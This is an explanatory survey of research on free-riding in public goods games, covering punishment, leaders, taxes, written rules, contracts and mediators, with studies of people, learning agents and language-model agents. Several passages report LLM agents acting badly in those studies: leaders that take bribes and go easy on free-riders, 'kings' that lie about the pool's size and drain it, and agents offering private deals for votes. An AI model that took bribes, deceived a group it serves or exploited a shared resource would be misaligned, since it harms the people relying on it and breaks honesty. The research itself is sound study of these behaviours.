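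People will even choose to join a group where they can be punished. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose in each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything they could. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The result held in five and was weaker in the other two. Several of the language models that later played a version of this game also favoured the group with sanctions.

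### When contributors are the target

Free-riders in these games can also punish contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same four-person game for ten rounds in fixed groups, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. They define antisocial punishment as punishing a member who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished free-riders, but they differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens it was about as harsh as the punishment of people who gave less. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across cities, and they were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. In some cities, punishment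 didn't increase cooperation.

Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Participants never learned who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. People who had lost more to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

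A little antisocial punishment can remove the deterrent. In the seven-agent game, one punishment token from each of the other six costs a free-rider 18 tokens, more than the 15.43 it gains by withholding. But if an agent also expects to receive one punishment token when it contributes, it loses 3 tokens to punishment by contributing and 18 by withholding. The difference of 15 is less than the 15.43 gain, so free-riding pays again.

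### Who will do the punishing?

Even without antisocial punishment, deterrence in this example depends on all six punishers, because five tokens take only 15 from the free-rider, which is less than it gained. Yet once the contributions are in, an agent that punishes ends the round with 26.4 tokens instead of 27.4 and gets nothing for it that round. Selfish agents that will not meet again therefore have no reason to punish, so their threat to do so is not credible.

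Punishing can be profitable if the agents will meet again. When a free-rider starts contributing its 20 tokens each round, each of the others gains about 4.6 tokens a round. An agent that spent all six punishment tokens itself would recover them within two rounds, provided the free-rider kept contributing. But the other five would gain just as much without spending anything, so each agent would rather wait for another to punish, which is called second-order free-riding.

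*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models groups that pick some of their contributors at random to punish free-riders and share the burden. If the fines are large enough and enough members punish, both full cooperation and full defection become stable. The population still ends in full defection from a wider range of starting points, including any in which half or less of it cooperates. The model shows how a group can lighten the burden of punishment by sharing it, but it assumes that contributors punish when chosen, so it does not explain why a selfish member would do so.

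### Punishing those who don't punish

One proposed answer is to punish members who fail to punish, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm in 1986. In the seven-agent game, an agent that skips its turn to punish saves only 1 token, and another agent can spend 1 token to take 3 from it. This reduces the duty from six tokens to one, but someone still has to spend that token, and anyone who doesn't would have to be punished in turn, with no obvious end to the chain.

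*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested punishment by other members with ten learning agents in a one-step public goods game. Contributors gave up 1 to add 3 to the pool. Punishers also contributed, and for each defector they gave up another 0.35 to impose a fine of 2. Agents could also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1.

When punishers fined both defectors and contributors that didn't punish, universal punishing became a stable outcome, but the population had to start close enough to it. Dong and colleagues show three learning runs, one of which reached it. When punishers fined only defectors, no starting point led to lasting cooperation. In that case, a contributor that doesn't punish earns 0.35 more than a punisher for every defector in the group, so learning steadily moves agents from punishing to merely contributing, and defectors then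 take over.

*Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) describes a different problem, which arises when punishment succeeds. Once everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so members that would punish a free-rider act and earn exactly the same as members that wouldn't. The number of punishers can then dwindle by chance, and there may be too few left to stop free-riders when they eventually reappear.

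### A fund paid in advance

A group can avoid this through pool punishment, in which it collects the money for punishment before anyone contributes. Members that don't pay into the fund are then visible even when there are no free-riders, and the fund can fine them too. In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues found that in theory such a fund can prevail over individual punishment, but only if it fines members that don't pay into it.

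Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, studied such a fund in a simulated population where players interact with their neighbours on a grid and copy those who do better. Punishers contribute to the public good and pay 1 into the fund. Ordinary cooperators contribute only to the public good, and defectors contribute to neither. The fund fines defectors γ and ordinary cooperators a fraction δ of γ.

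Punishers displaced cooperators only when δ × γ was above 1, which made not paying into the fund cost more than paying. With δ = 0.5, cooperators eliminated punishers when the full fine, γ, was 1.99, but punishers eliminated cooperators when it was 2.01. The fund could cover its costs only after the cooperators had died out. It could then stay solvent with up to half the population defecting, if the fines and the returns from cooperation were high enough.

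Suppose the fund in the seven-agent game charges each member 1 token a round. If one agent neither pays nor contributes, the other six provide exactly the six punishment tokens needed to deter it. If two agents defect, the fund receives five tokens but needs 12. A larger charge would cover this, but members pay the charge every round. Unlike individual punishment, a fund therefore reduces earnings even when everyone contributes, from 32 tokens each to 31 with the 1-token charge.

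Sasaki and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Fining members who don't pay into the fund assumes a rule that they should pay, and the models don't explain how a group comes to accept such a rule. Some groups appoint a leader to punish free-riders, but they also have to agree to appoint one.

### The freedom to leave

Optional participation may help punishment get started. Suppose agents can stay out of the pool for a safe income of 22 tokens. When most agents free-ride, an agent earns more by leaving. But agents that form a new pool in which everyone contributes earn 32 tokens each, so others come back, and free-riders follow. Punishing costs little while there are few free-riders. Christoph Hauert and colleagues showed in 2007 that when players copy those who do well, punishment can become established during these phases, but that this is much harder when participation is compulsory.

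This result is not very robust. The agents that Dong and colleagues studied could also stay out, but punishers still lost to contributors that didn't punish. Hauert's model also doesn't let anyone punish contributors. When David Rand and Martin Nowak allowed every type of player to punish every other type in 2011, punishment no longer increased cooperation. Players used it mainly to protect themselves against competitors.

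Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found an exception. Their model has four kinds of player: cooperators who punish defectors, cooperators who don't punish, defectors who punish cooperators, and defectors who don't punish. In a population that mixes freely, defectors win whenever the multiplier is below the group size, as it is in any social dilemma of this kind.

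On a grid, the outcome can be different. With groups of five and a multiplier of 3.8, cooperators survived by clustering together, and antisocial punishment had almost no effect. With a multiplier of 3, cooperators could not survive without punishing, but those that punished could still take over if punishing reduced their own payoff by a moderate amount. Defectors that didn't punish surrounded the punishing cooperators and kept the antisocial punishers away. These defectors were also second-order free-riders, because they left it to others to punish cooperators.

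Punishing cooperators can spread this way only in a very large population with stable neighbourhoods. Even on a grid of 640,000 players, they came close to dying out before they spread. The result gives little reason to expect the same among seven agents that share one pool, because other agents can't shield any one of them from the rest.

### Paying punishers in reputation or rewards

Punishing free-riders may also benefit the punisher if it earns a good reputation. Others may see someone who gives something up to punish free-riders as trustworthy and prefer to deal with them. Imposing a fine costs the punisher something, unlike refusing to help in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, so the reputation has to be worth more than that cost.

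Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested punishment between agents in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. Five learning agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent in a pair they didn't belong to (third-party punishment), or both. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, but an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. Punishing a defector also raised the punisher's public reputation by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some versions, agents could choose their partners by reputation.

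When punishing a defector brought a net loss, no population learned to punish or to cooperate. When Dasgupta and Musolesi raised the payment to 12 points, so that punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate. These results are fairly weak evidence against reputation as a motive, because they come from one set of costs and the agents had to discover for themselves that a good reputation attracts partners. They are stronger evidence that ordinary learners punish when they profit from it directly. The payments came from outside the game, and a group that had to fund them itself would face another public goods problem.

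With the larger payment, populations with third-party punishment cooperated more often, but those with direct punishment earned more in total. Agents using direct punishment punished almost indiscriminately at first, and cooperation rose sharply only after about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. By then, they had seen enough defectors to learn whom to punish, and they rarely punished cooperators afterwards. With third-party punishment, cooperation rose so quickly that agents had few defectors to learn from, and they kept punishing some cooperators. Each such mistake reduced the pair's combined earnings by 13 points. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most often but earned the least in total.

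Language models may not respond at all to the option of punishing one another. Small Qwen models did not cooperate more when they had it.

### Agents that sanction alike

Dong and colleagues proposed a solution based on homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another. Their method encourages agents that behave alike in the game to reward and punish alike. If two agents harvest apples and one of them rewards the cleaners, the other learns to reward them too, so it can't leave the rewarding to its neighbour.

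In the one-step game, universal punishing became stable again when contributors and punishers were also given a 20% chance of switching to whichever of the two strategies was more common. It was stable from a wider range of starting points than when punishers fined those who didn't punish.

In the simulated worlds Cleanup and Harvest, each agent learned one policy for moving and another for choosing whether to reward, punish or ignore each of the others. Each sanction, whether a reward or a punishment, lowered the giver's own score by a tenth of its effect on the recipient. An algorithm grouped agents by what they did, such as cleaning or harvesting, and training penalized an agent more the further its sanctions diverged from those of similar agents.

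In a five-agent Cleanup group, some harvesters began to reward cleaners after about 2 million steps, while others harvested apples without rewarding the cleaners. The group's earnings rose and fell until about 3.3 million steps, when the harvesters began to sanction in the same way and the group settled into three harvesters rewarding two cleaners. Without the homophily penalty, groups of five and ten agents did worse than groups using any other method compared, including LIO and inequity aversion. This is good evidence that second-order free-riding was limiting these learners, and that the penalty, not just the ability to sanction, solved the problem.

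But the problem was easier because sanctions took few tokens to impose. If each token spent on punishment took 10 from its target in the pool game, two tokens would deter a free-rider instead of six. Homophily also favours whatever the majority of similar agents already do. In the one-step game, it strengthens punishing when punishers outnumber the other contributors, but eliminates punishers faster when they are in the minority.

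Like other forms of reward shaping, the penalty is vulnerable when agents have different owners, because each owner would do better to remove it from its own agent and leave the sanctioning to the others.

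## Can leaders, taxes and written rules stop free-riding?

When members of a group punish one another, each would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Many human groups therefore make enforcement somebody's job by appointing officials, collecting taxes and writing down rules.

In principle, a tax could stop free-riding in the seven-agent pool game. Suppose a collector takes 90% of every token that an agent keeps and divides the proceeds equally among all seven. An agent that keeps a token has 0.1 left and gets back about 0.129 as its share of the tax, for a total of 0.229. The pool would have returned the same amount, so at any higher tax rate the agent does better by contributing. Once everyone contributes, there is nothing to tax, and each agent ends with 32 tokens. But the collector has to know what each agent kept, and it needs a reason to collect the tax from everyone.

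### What lasting commons have in common

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes a long search for the rules that successful communities share. Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. They recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, where and when, but no specific rule separated the successes from the failures. The team also found no community that relied on the threat theorists describe, which is to stop cooperating for good after one violation.

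The communities that lasted did have broader features in common. Ostrom published them in 1990 as eight design principles, and later researchers refined the wording:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members who benefit more also bear more of the costs.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
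5. A first violation brings a small penalty, and repeated violations bring larger ones.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation manage it together.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies that had evaluated the principles and found the principles well supported. But research on existing communities can't easily rule out that existing trust leads people both to hold regular meetings and to look after their forests.

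In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and two colleagues let participants pay to fine one another. The fines reduced overuse but left the groups poorer overall. Groups that could talk first, and then chose to adopt fines, earned 90% of the maximum even after paying them. Since these groups chose the fines themselves, they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

In a similar experiment in Colombia, some villagers faced an official limit on how much they could take, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection each round. They took more than villagers who had no limit but could talk to one another. This suggests that conversation can work better than a weakly enforced rule, but not that imposed rules are worse than none.

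### Planners that set taxes and shares

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which a learning program, the planner, takes the place of the government and taxes workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own welfare, while the planner learns to maximise everyone's. Training is unstable because the workers and the planner keep changing the problem the other has to solve. The researchers therefore exposed the workers to random taxes before letting the planner optimise its own.

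The learned taxes outperformed a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four workers, they scored 8% higher than the formula on a measure of welfare that favours the poor, and 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned taxes still did better when high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

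This is only indirect evidence about free-riding, because the workers have no joint project to neglect. They also can't hide income or privately influence the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers responding only in the ways the simulation includes.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a learned rule on people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a game much closer to the seven-agent one. Four players contributed to a pool for ten rounds, the pool grew by the same factor of 1.6, and the planner decided how to divide it. One player had 10 coins per round and the other three had between 2 and 10 each.

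The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people contribute and vote. They then trained the planner to win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use again. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against payouts proportional to the amount each player contributed, and 54.5% against payouts proportional to the fraction of their coins each player contributed. It resembled this last rival, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

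The planner's goal was popularity, and the votes are good evidence that it succeeded. They are weaker evidence that its rule is a new remedy for free-riding, because payouts in proportion to contributions already remove the dilemma by giving each player 1.6 coins for every coin contributed. Both rules also require the planner to be able to withhold the proceeds from people who didn't contribute, which is impossible with a true public good.

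In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a planner managed a pool of resources that could run out. In each round, the planner distributed resources to four players, who kept as much as they liked and returned the rest. The returned resources grew before the next round. The researchers tested 40 groups of people under each of four rules, for up to 40 rounds.

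| How the planner divided resources | Pools that lasted 40 rounds | Groups with all four players still active | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equally, half in proportion to returns | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| By the learned policy | 65% | More than half of those that lasted | Just over 0.2 |

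Under equal division, a player that returned nothing received as much as anyone else. The proportional rule prevented this, but a player that returned nothing once received nothing in the next round, so it had nothing to return and could never recover. The learned planner also cut players off, but usually only for a short time, and it was more generous when the pool was fuller. Players under the planner kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner, which performed about as well and was more popular.

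### Leaders whom agents elect

A leader may influence how people use a resource without controlling it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to the GovSim lake, where groups of 8 or 20 agents fished for up to six rounds. The leader proposes a policy each round, but the agents choose their own catches. After the harvest, only the leader sees what everyone caught, and it reports to the group, truthfully or not.

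Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed leader, and some elected one of four candidates every round. The candidates' prompts gave them different goals. Competitive candidates were to outdo the group, individualistic ones to maximise their own catch, prosocial ones to maximise the group's catch, and altruistic ones to help the group even if it left them worse off.

The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. They also caught 16.7% more fish and survived 35.5% longer than groups with fixed leaders. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

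| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived (of 6) | Equality of catches (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |

Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Prosocial and altruistic candidates usually won, while competitive ones often received no votes. But groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elections and shared the fish more equally. In groups with elections, competitive candidates sometimes overfished while altruists took very little.

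Leadership may not account for the whole gain over leaderless groups. In eight-agent groups with elections, four agents were candidates. The prompts told some of them to care about the group, so they fished less, and the leaderless groups had no such members. With honest prompts, GPT-4o groups still caught 171 when three of the four candidates were self-interested. When the prompts permitted deception, groups with the same mix caught only 122, hardly more than groups without a leader.

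### Laws that agents write themselves

An elected leader at the lake can only ask for restraint, but agents in Rehm's simulated fishery can pass laws that bind one another. Five agents fish there, and each needs 7 tons a month. After each harvest, they can propose laws written as short Python programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the simulation and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member.

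The rise in starvation-free runs when fish were plentiful, from 52.5% to 75.0%, is only weak evidence that such laws help. The p-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone, but after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made it is 0.211, which is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The benefit vanished when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls until it can supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. Somebody starved or the fishery collapsed in every run without laws and in all but one run in 40 with them.

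The agents wrote laws to reduce their numbers but voted nearly all of them down. Across all versions of the game, 16.9% of proposals would have removed members named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Self-interest is part of the reason, since the member who leaves bears all the harm while everyone else benefits. In the harshest version, agents supported a law that would remove them only 6% of the time, but even agents that the law would have spared supported it only 18% of the time. Many of these laws were also harsher than a full lake required, as 91 of 118 would have removed at least two members.

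The way a ballot presented a law affected whether models approved it. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on versions of a single law. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the member it would remove, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 15.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 tons raised the rate to 27.5%, because agents were much more willing to distribute savings than to expel one another. Extended reasoning also raised it to 27.5%, but all of those successes involved removing members.

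### Leaders who take bribes

An enforcer with real power can trade leniency for personal gain. Baltaji and Varshney studied this in 4,320 games, each played by five copies of either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents play 15 rounds with 10 points each. One agent leads throughout and can fine the others at no expense to itself. In some games, the other members can also offer the leader points with a private note. The leader can accept the points and still impose a fine.

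When GPT-5.6 Luna led for its own benefit, it fined members that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no bribe and 1.8 if they did. At a marginal return of 0.5, a member gains 5 points by keeping all 10 of its points instead of contributing them. A fine of 7.7 would deter it, but a fine of 1.8 plus a bribe of 1 point would not. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first still showed favouritism, fining free-riders 2.3 points without a bribe and 0.7 with one. Claude Haiku 5.5's members almost never offered bribes, but its leaders often fined so heavily that the fines used up much of what the group had gained by cooperating.

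Baltaji and Varshney then published each round's contributions, offers to the leader, accepted payments and fines. They also tested groups in which a scripted free-rider contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the group's earnings when members could pay the leader. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Leader's instructions | Luna | Luna, with scripted free-rider | Haiku | Haiku, with scripted free-rider |
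|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Also maximise the group's | −1.5%* | −12.4% | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
| Put the group's first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure probably backfired because it showed everyone that free-riding with a small bribe worked. In Luna's groups with a scripted free-rider, the other members offered their leaders 9 to 16 times as much in bribes when the records were public. Haiku's members didn't copy the bribes, but under some leaders they contributed less after seeing someone persistently free-ride. Members had no way to replace a bad leader in either case. The experiment disclosed everything at once, so it can't show whether disclosing the free-rider's behaviour or the leader's did more damage.

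### Managers who stay in office

Elections let members remove a bad leader if they choose to. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in groups of five, with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. A manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, and each token spent on rewards adds 3. In most versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds of a 20-round game.

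The least cooperative models contributed far more often in groups with managers, but those groups could also talk, and the groups without managers could not. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and always did with one. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to doing so in 56–76% of cases. Talk alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so the manager may have added little. Groups of different models are better evidence because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in mixtures that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the one that didn't.

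Voters rarely replaced a manager. Single-model groups kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. Opponents of the manager often split their votes among several challengers. Nearly everyone in the mixed groups was contributing, so voters there may also have had little reason to replace the manager.

Paying managers encouraged agents to offer private deals for votes. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen did so when the job was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did when it came with a salary of 5 tokens a round. Hiding who had imposed a punishment led several models to break slightly more promises, but Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times and reported no measure of variation, so small differences are weak evidence.

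### Kings who can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines power that comes with no duty to enforce rules. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and what remains doubles, up to the original $120. An agent earns a point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar the group leaves in the pool.

In three versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a king can take everything left in the pool. In the last version, the king also announces the pool's size and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per model and version.

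| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Survival fell by up to 87.3% across all eleven models that Borah tested. Yet even a selfish king has reason to preserve the pool. Suppose the others take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes everything earns 25 points once, while one that takes $15 earns 20 points and lets the pool grow back to $120 for the next round. Taking everything is the better choice only in the last round, and in runs that survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings waited until then to take a large share. Most of the early collapses therefore look like mistakes that lowered the king's own score, as well as exploitation of the others.

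### Who gives the enforcer a reason?

Some of these troubled institutions follow Ostrom's principles fairly closely, as the table shows.

| Institution | Members help make the rules | Monitors are users or answer to them | Penalties grow with repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Economist's taxes | No | No | No |
| Learned division of the pool (2022) | They vote between two rules | No | No |
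| Learned allocation from the pool (2024) | No | No | Partly, through short exclusions |
| Elected leaders at the lake | They elect a policy | Yes | No |
| Laws that agents write | Yes | Yes | If agents pass such a law |
| Leaders open to bribes | No | Yes | If the leader chooses |
| Elected managers | They elect the manager | Yes | If the manager chooses |
| Kings | No | Yes | No |

All of the simulations have clear boundaries, because the researchers decide who plays. None has several layers of organisation or a government that could recognise the group's rights. Koster and colleagues' learned rules link what players receive to what they contribute, as the second principle recommends, but in the other simulations this link depends on the leader or the laws. Players can settle disputes through group discussion at the lake and in most of the managers' games.

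The leader that takes bribes satisfies the monitoring principle, because it is a member of the group and shares in the pool. But that share may be too small to deter it from taking bribes. In the seven-agent game, a leader that makes a free-rider contribute gains about 4.6 tokens a round, and the free-rider gives up 15.4. If the leader instead accepts a bribe between these amounts and lets the free-riding continue, both are better off, while the other five agents lose 4.6 tokens each. Such a bribe exists whenever the marginal return is below 0.5.

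A salary can give a leader a reason to stay honest, but only if a dishonest leader is likely to lose it. Suppose a leader earns 5 extra tokens a round and expects to stay for ten more rounds. Taking one bribe earns it at most 10.9 tokens more than enforcing the rule, so it should refuse if the bribe would raise its chance of losing the job immediately by at least 22 percentage points. Somebody has to watch the leader and organise its removal. An honest leader benefits even the members who don't help with that work, so each would rather leave it to the others.

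Automatic enforcement avoids this regress within the group. In Rehm's fishery, software carried out every law that passed, so no agent needed a reason to enforce it. But the agents could rely on the software only because someone outside the group ran it.

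## Do binding agreements work better than the other designs?

If an outside system can enforce the agents' agreements, they may not need leaders or punishers. They can sign a contract that attaches payments to their actions, or let a mediator act for them based on which other agents have also delegated to it. In the first experiment to compare these two designs against repetition and reputation, language models cooperated most under contracts and next most with mediators. But the groups had at most three members, and agreements become harder to reach as groups grow.

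### How the two designs work

Suppose the seven agents sign a contract under which a member pays 0.8 tokens for every token it withholds, and the other six split the payment equally. Withholding a token normally gains an agent 0.771 tokens, so under the contract the agent loses about 0.029 tokens for each one it withholds. The table shows how many tokens an agent has at the end of the round.

| What the other six do | Agent contributes, no contract | Agent withholds, no contract | Agent contributes, with contract | Agent withholds, with contract |
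|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 32.0 | 47.4 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| None contribute | 4.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

With the contract, contributing is the best choice whatever the others do, even in a single round. If everyone contributes, nobody pays anything.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it announces that it will contribute each member's 20 tokens if all seven agents delegate to it, and will otherwise keep its members' tokens out of the pool. If six agents delegate, the seventh gets 32 tokens by joining them and 20 by withholding. If any other agent stays out, an agent gets the same payoff whether it delegates or withholds, so delegating is never worse than withholding.

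### From Coase to one-sided promises

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often resolve the harm they do one another by bargaining. If smoke from a steel mill costs a laundry more than the mill saves by emitting it, the laundry can pay the mill to stop and both will be better off. George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Economists still dispute its relevance to real problems, according to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020). Some would make it the starting point for policy, while one critic said it applies only in a "fairyland" without transaction costs.

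How agents make their agreements matters a great deal. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied players who promise to pay one another for certain actions. These promises are binding even if no one else accepts them. In one example, two players can each provide a unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3, so each gains 2 if both contribute.

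If each promised the other 2 for contributing, both would contribute. But a player that expects this promise can do better by offering slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including its own. The other player then contributes, while the player that made the offer contributes nothing and ends with almost 3. Each player can get almost 3 this way, but they have only 4 to share. No pair of promises can give both players that much, so full contribution is not an equilibrium.

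This failure depends on the payoffs and does not extend to groups of three or more, where one-sided promises can support full contribution in a symmetric game like the seven-agent one. An agent can commit to contributing by promising each of the others a large payment if it withholds. In a pair, the other player could cancel this commitment by promising the money back. In a group of seven, an agent that tried to cancel it would receive one payment but have to return six. However, agents can commit to withholding in the same way, so the equilibrium in which nobody contributes also remains.

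### Contracts that everyone must accept

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement-learning agents make contracts. One agent proposes payments that depend on what the agents do, and any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the simulation adds the payments to their rewards, so no agent can break the contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if only one agent can propose contracts, and it has a rich enough set to choose from, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total. This is a much stronger result than the folk theorem, which allows bad equilibria too. The proposer benefits from maximising the total because it can keep nearly all of the gain. In the seven-agent game, the others get 20 tokens each without a contract and 32 with the levy, so the proposer can charge each of them almost 12 tokens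 for signing. It ends with nearly 104 tokens, and the other six end with barely more than 20 each.

The argument relies on agents accepting any contract that benefits them. If they vote simultaneously, two agents may both reject a good contract, since neither could put it into effect by accepting alone. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent can use its own contract to raise its payoff from rejecting another agent's.

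The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the public goods game, the contract was a levy like the one above. In Cleanup, the other agents paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed, and in Harvest, an agent that picked an apple in a sparse patch paid the others. The researchers designed these contracts, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

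In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at every group size. In larger groups playing Cleanup and Harvest, standard training often failed, probably because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, and only then trained them to propose and accept contracts. In the more complex games, groups trained this way almost always earned at least as much as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where selfish agents had plenty of apples and did best without a contract.

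These results are good evidence that a well-designed contract can change how selfish learners behave. They are weaker evidence that eight agents would agree on such a contract, because only two randomly chosen agents' votes counted while the group was learning which contracts to propose and accept.

Contracts can compensate players who would lose by cooperating, which mediators can't do. In one of the games, an ambulance is stuck behind a line of cars and loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would be worse off if they slowed down to let it through, so they would never delegate to a mediator that made them do so. Under a contract, the ambulance can give them points to make up for the delay.

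### Mediators that learn

The idea of a mediator comes from *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006). The mediator reliably follows a plan it has announced in advance, but it can't force players to delegate to it. The paper also shows that in symmetric games, some plan always maximises the group's total payoff and makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

In a complex game, nobody may know what that plan is. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside selfish agents in variants of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The mediator's goal was to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it. With this goal alone, it could fail to attract agents, partly because some preferred to exploit those that had delegated.

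The pool game shows how this can happen. If six of the seven agents delegate, each token the mediator contributes for them returns about 1.37 tokens to the six together. A mediator that maximizes only their total payoff will therefore contribute, and the seventh agent will get 47.4 tokens by staying out. To deter that, the mediator has to withhold its members' tokens, even though this lowers their payoff.

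Ivanov and colleagues solved the problem by adding constraints to the mediator's training that gave agents a reason to delegate. Mediators could also do more for the group when agents had to commit for several steps at a time instead of deciding at every step.

### Six models and four dilemmas

CoopEval, the comparison that Tewolde and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested contracts and mediators alongside repetition and reputation. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each of these six models to maximise its own points and had them play in every possible combination, three times each. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four dilemmas:

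- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing.
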